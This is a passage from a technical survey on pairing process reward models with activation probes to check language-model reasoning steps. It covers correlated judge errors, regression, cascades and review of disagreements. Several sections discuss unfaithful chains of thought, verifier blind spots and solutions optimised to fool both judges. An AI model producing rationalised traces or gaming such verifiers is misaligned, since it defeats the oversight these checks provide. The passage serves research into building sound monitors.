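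The model may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations, a distinction that *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also draws. A probe for valid reasoning also may not track validity. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), such a probe was highly accurate on cases similar to its training data but fell to chance or below on cases where the model had been misled.

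Developers can instead train a probe on faithfulness labels, but results so far are mixed. Angdembay and colleagues could distinguish faithful from unfaithful traces in Llama 3.1 8B only when the answer was wrong, and in Qwen2.5-7B only when it was correct. They found no single direction that worked for both correct and wrong answers.

Researchers can show that a model used a step only by changing the text or the computation, as in the resampling experiments and CRV's repairs. These tests also need careful interpretation. Angdembay and colleagues examined a measure that removes one step at a time and records how much the probability of the final answer changes. A larger change was meant to indicate a more faithful trace, but the measure's AUROC against human labels was 0.349, worse than guessing. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when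 a step is missing, while an answer supported by a rationalisation depends more on the exact text.

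## Combining the two scores

A PRM can miss errors in an unfamiliar subject, and a probe can give a sound step a low score because the problem is hard. Combining their scores could work better than using either alone, provided the two make different mistakes. Otherwise, the second judge adds computation without improving accuracy.

### Why the errors have to differ

Suppose 5% of steps are wrong, and each judge flags 70% of the wrong steps and 5% of the sound ones. In 1,000 steps, each judge flags on average 35 of the 50 wrong steps and 47.5 of the 950 sound ones, so a step it flags has a 42% chance of being wrong.

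If the judges err independently, 49% of the wrong steps (0.7²) and 0.25% of the sound ones (0.05²) get flags from both, so a step with two flags has a 91% chance of being wrong. If the judges always agree, the second flag adds no information and the chance is 42%, the same as after one flag.

The two judges' flags have to be independent among the wrong steps and among the sound steps separately. Across all steps, any two competent judges often agree because both respond to correctness. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 steps when the flags are partly correlated within each group.

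| Correlation | Steps with two flags | Share of these that are wrong | Steps with one flag | Wrong steps with no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 91% | 111 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 38 | 70% | 89 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 54% | 56 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 83 | 42% | 0 | 15 |

A correlation of only 0.2 removes much of the benefit. Both judges then wrongly flag the same 1.2% of sound steps, almost five times as many as if they were independent. Sound steps are so common that this produces many false alarms.

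A PRM's scores and a probe's scores seem likely to be somewhat correlated, since both depend on the same text. Both may give a low score to a valid but unusual trick and a high score to a false step in routine wording. Training both judges on labels from the same language model could also lead them to make the same mistakes.

If the two flags are independent, requiring both finds only 49% of the wrong steps. Accepting either flag finds 91% of them, but then only 33% of the flagged steps are wrong.

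### Logistic regression on both scores

The simplest way to use both scores is to fit a weight for each:

p = σ( w₁ s_PRM + w₂ s_probe + b )

Here s_PRM and s_probe are the two scores for a step, and p is the estimated probability that the step is correct. Adding the scores makes sense because adding terms inside σ multiplies the odds, as in the example above. Before any flags, the odds that a step is wrong are 1 to 19. Each independent flag multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.05 = 14, giving 14 to 19 after one flag and 196 to 19 after two, the 42% and 91% above. If the judges overlap, the fitted weights shrink so the regression doesn't count the same evidence twice.

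The regression has only three numbers to fit, so it needs few labelled steps, but each step must have both scores. Ni and colleagues fitted it on 200 questions and tested it on Qwen3-8B's traces. The table gives the PR-AUC for finding wrong steps.

| Judge | MATH | GSM8K | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReProbe alone | 0.529 | 0.594 | 0.260 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K alone | 0.586 | 0.613 | 0.301 |
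| The same PRM with ReProbe | 0.613 | 0.674 | 0.318 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B alone | 0.531 | 0.702 | 0.310 |
| The same PRM with ReProbe | 0.573 | 0.710 | 0.327 |

Every combined score did better than either score alone. The average gain over the better of the two scores was 0.035 with the PRM800K model and 0.022 with the other PRM, although the gain on MATH was larger with the other PRM. The gain of 0.008 on GSM8K could easily be due to chance, because that test set has only about 63 wrong steps.

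Choosing a different PRM sometimes helped more than adding the probe. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B alone scored 0.702, while the PRM800K model reached only 0.674 with ReProbe. On MATH the order reversed, with the PRM800K model alone scoring 0.586 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scoring 0.573 with ReProbe. The two PRMs evidently have different strengths, so combining them might also have improved the results. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that adding a second score helps, but not that the second score has to come from activations.

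The 2026 paper repeats the preprint's figures and does not add its stronger hidden-state probe to the regression. On GSM8K, the self-labelled version of that probe scored 0.673 alone, matching the combination of the older probe and the PRM800K model, but it scored lower than that combination on MATH and ProofNet. Adding the stronger probe to a PRM might help more than adding the older one, or the stronger probe might overlap more with the PRM.

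It's also not entirely clear which probe the regression used. Both versions of the paper describe it as the one trained on DeepSeek's labels, but its three scores match those of the self-labelled probe in the main results. This uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison with the PRMs.

Another concern is that the 200 questions came from the training set. If the probe had already learned from them, its scores would look more reliable than they are on new questions, and the regression would give the probe too much weight. Developers can avoid this by fitting the weights on questions that neither judge trained on.

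Fixed weights can also become wrong when the subject changes. A regression fitted on mathematics, where the PRMs were usually stronger, might give the PRM too much weight on planning and general questions, where ReProbe had its largest leads over the PRMs. Ni and colleagues did not test the combination on those tasks.

### One model with both inputs

A single model that receives both the text and the activations can learn more complicated rules than a weighted sum. For example, it could learn to rely on the activations except when a step contains a calculation. But it needs many more labelled examples with saved activations, and it can overfit or make little use of one of its inputs.

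Li and Zhu tried this with HSRM, their judge of whole solutions. They trained each version five times on Qwen3-1.7B's solutions to GSM8K problems and used it to choose among eight solutions. The two versions that took activations as input used those from the generator's last four layers at the end of every step.

| Input | Parameters | Accuracy of chosen answers | AUROC within a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
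| Text | 2.6 million | 82.2% ± 0.3 | 0.519 |
| Activations | 3.7 million | 86.9% ± 0.7 | 0.724 |
| Text and activations | 4.8 million | 86.2% ± 0.6 | 0.707 |

Adding text did not help. The drop of about 0.6 percentage points is no larger than the variation between training runs, so it is only weak evidence that adding text does harm.

These results need not conflict with those for ReProbe. To help, a second judge must be informative as well as different from the first, and HSRM's text component, trained from scratch, was barely informative. Ni and colleagues added their probe to PRMs that had already learned a great deal of mathematics. HSRM's hybrid model therefore tests whether a weak text reader improves a good activation judge, not whether a PRM would.

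The measurements also differ. PR-AUC can increase with small improvements in the ranking of steps, while best-of-eight accuracy changes only when the judge's selection switches between a correct and an incorrect final answer. Li and Zhu's labels also covered only final answers, so their hybrid was not directly trained to find faulty steps.

Guo and colleagues report that combining SWIFT, their linear judge, with conventional reward models further improves best-of-N selection. That result fits this explanation, because conventional reward models are usually large pretrained language models. A direct test would add a pretrained PRM's score to HSRM's and compare the combined score with each one alone on the same solutions.

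### Passing doubtful steps to a PRM

The methods above run both judges on every step. A cascade first runs the judge that needs less compute, then sends only some of the steps to the other. Ni and colleagues built one in which ReProbe estimates the chance that each step is wrong. If the estimate exceeds a threshold t, the PRM scores the step instead. Otherwise, the step keeps ReProbe's score.

| Judge | MATH | ProofNet |
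|---|---|---|
| ReProbe, hidden states | 0.514 | 0.260 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 0.585 | 0.301 |
| Cascade, t = 0.1 | 0.601 | 0.303 |
| Cascade, t = 0.2 | 0.590 | 0.273 |
| Cascade, t = 0.3 | 0.585 | 0.234 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the cascade matched the PRM's PR-AUC on MATH and skipped 56% of the PRM's evaluations. On ProofNet, the same threshold made the cascade worse than either judge alone. To match the PRM there, the cascade had to use a threshold of 0.1, which skipped 31% of evaluations. A threshold chosen on MATH could therefore work poorly on proofs.

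One possible reason for the poor result is that the cascade mixes two scales in one ranking. Suppose the PRM rarely gives an error score above 0.02. A score of 0.1 would then be a strong warning, but the step would still rank below sound steps that ReProbe scored at 0.25 and never passed to the PRM. Calibrating both judges to the same scale could reduce this problem.

Even with calibrated scores, a cascade misses any wrong step that the probe confidently accepts, because the PRM never scores it. In the earlier example, a probe that sends on only the steps it flags would send the PRM 35 of the 50 wrong steps, and an independent PRM would confirm about 24 of them. The first judge in a cascade should therefore use a low threshold for flagging steps, so that it misses few errors even if it also flags many sound steps.

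Skipping 56% of the evaluations saves less than 56% of the computation, because a PRM must read the first five steps of a solution to score the sixth. If the cascade skipped steps at random in a six-step solution, about the average length in the MATH test, the PRM would still read about 79% of the steps.

The reported running times suggest that the saving could disappear. On 500 MATH solutions, ReProbe takes about 13 seconds and this PRM takes 37. If the PRM still reads 79% of the steps, and the skipped steps all fall in solutions it can ignore completely, it takes about 29 seconds. The cascade then takes about 42 seconds, longer than the PRM alone. Storing the activations during generation could reduce the probe's share of the time. The saving should also be larger with a generative PRM, which writes a separate analysis of each step.

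The savings from a cascade of two text judges also depend on how much less computation the smaller judge needs. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports results for a compressed 0.6-billion-parameter reward model backed by an 8-billion-parameter one, on 1,000 problems. Sending 25% of cases to the large model recovered 84% of the difference in accuracy between the two models and saved about half the computation. However, that difference was small, from 80.0% to 81.8%. In another pair, the compressed model took as long to run as the larger one, so a cascade could not save time.

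### Choosing when to pass a step on

A cascade can also reject a step without asking the expensive judge. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) treats the choice among accepting, rejecting and passing on as a trade-off between mistakes and the number of expensive checks. The aim is to minimise

P(pass on) + λ₁ P(accept | bad) + λ₂ P(reject | good)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two kinds of mistake matter. Dividing λ₁ by the share of bad items, and λ₂ by the share of good ones, gives the costs a and b of a single mistake of each kind, measured in expensive checks.

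Suppose the low-compute judge's score w is the true probability that an item is good. Then the expected loss is a(1 − w) for accepting the item, bw for rejecting it and 1 for passing it on. With a = 20 and b = 5, the best policy is to accept items that score above 0.95, reject those below 0.2 and pass on everything in between.

This policy relies on the first judge being calibrated. If only 70% of the steps that score 0.95 are good, accepting one has an expected loss equal to 6 checks instead of 1. A probe can become this badly calibrated on new data, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues' logic probe did on AIME. An overconfident probe would accept many steps that it should have passed on, and the second judge would never check them.

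Retraining can hide this kind of failure. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) studied cascades in which a cheap model keeps learning from the verifier that checks its answers. The system's own measures stayed at 3%, which looked healthy, while the true error rate of the delivered answers reached 32%. The measures depended on the verifier, and the errors had shifted to cases where it could not detect them. This blind spot grew as the cheap model became more capable and shrank with a stronger verifier.

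The same thing could happen if developers repeatedly retrained a probe on a PRM's verdicts. The probe would learn to accept the PRM's mistakes, so the two judges' errors would become more alike. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* recommends regularly checking a small sample against trusted labels. Fifty randomly chosen answers would be enough to catch a failure of that size, since they would contain on average 16 errors at an error rate of 32%, but only one or two at 3%.

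### Sending disagreements to review

A system can also send the steps on which the judges disagree to a person or a stronger model for review. This needs no further training, only a cut-off for each judge. In the independent case above, exactly one judge flags 111 of 1,000 steps, and 21 of these are wrong. If the reviewer finds all 21 and the system treats every step flagged by both judges as wrong, it identifies about 45 of the 50 wrong steps, with two or three false alarms.

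The plan becomes less useful as the judges' errors become more alike. With a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer has only 56 steps to check, but about ten wrong steps get past both judges. If the judges always agree, the reviewer has no steps to check and misses 15 wrong ones. Judges that rarely disagree may therefore both be accurate, or they may share weaknesses. Reviewing a few random steps on which they agree would help distinguish these cases.

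The judges may also disagree because they were trained on different targets. In the earlier factorisation example, a PRM trained on local validity should flag the sign error at step 3. A probe trained on continuation value should still score the step fairly high, because the generator has a good chance of recovering. Both scores are correct, so the reviewer needs to know what each one means. A regression can combine them, but the labels used to fit it determine which target the combined score mostly measures.

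Reviewers make mistakes too, particularly about where an error is, but the figure of 45 steps in the example is based on a perfect reviewer. None of the experiments described here tested this procedure with a PRM and a probe, so its benefit in practice is unknown.

### Harder tests

The direct evidence for combining a PRM with a probe comes almost entirely from ordinary mathematics. Ni and colleagues tested their regression on three mathematics datasets and their cascade on two. On ProofNet, the dataset least similar to the probe's training problems, the regression's gains were modest and the cascade was most sensitive to its threshold.

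Li and Zhu tested HSRM's hybrid only on GSM8K. They also trained an activation-only version of HSRM on GSM8K or MATH-500 and tested it on OlympiadBench, where it beat EORM, the small text-only judge, at every generator size. This result does not show whether the hybrid transfers.

A PRM and a probe trained on correctness should both give a valid derivation a high score, even if the model did not use that derivation to reach its answer. Because the judges would agree, neither a regression on their scores nor a review of their disagreements would reveal that the trace is unfaithful. Detecting this would require training at least one judge on faithfulness labels.

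A combined score might be harder to exploit under optimisation. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 1% of solutions are wrong but fool the PRM completely, and that one in ten of these also fools the probe. The chance that 64 samples include one that fools both is about 6%, compared with 47% for the PRM alone. With 256 samples, the chance of fooling both rises to 23%. Reinforcement learning could make solutions that fool both more common, so a rare shared weakness might eventually matter as much as a common one.

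The way a system combines the two scores affects whether a high score from one judge can outweigh a low score from the other. Suppose a wrong solution scores 1.0 from the PRM and 0.3 from the probe, while a sound one scores 0.6 from both. The average ranks the wrong solution higher, at 0.65 against 0.60. The minimum ranks the sound one higher, at 0.6 against 0.3, but a low score from one unreliable judge can then give a good solution a low rank.

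Best-of-eight selection, as in the HSRM experiment, applies little of this pressure. Prasad and colleagues applied more when they trained a model on probe rewards and text-based ratings together, but those ratings did not judge correctness and the task was not step-by-step reasoning. To test this for reasoning, researchers could train one generator against a PRM, another against a probe and a third against both, then have people check the steps each generator writes.
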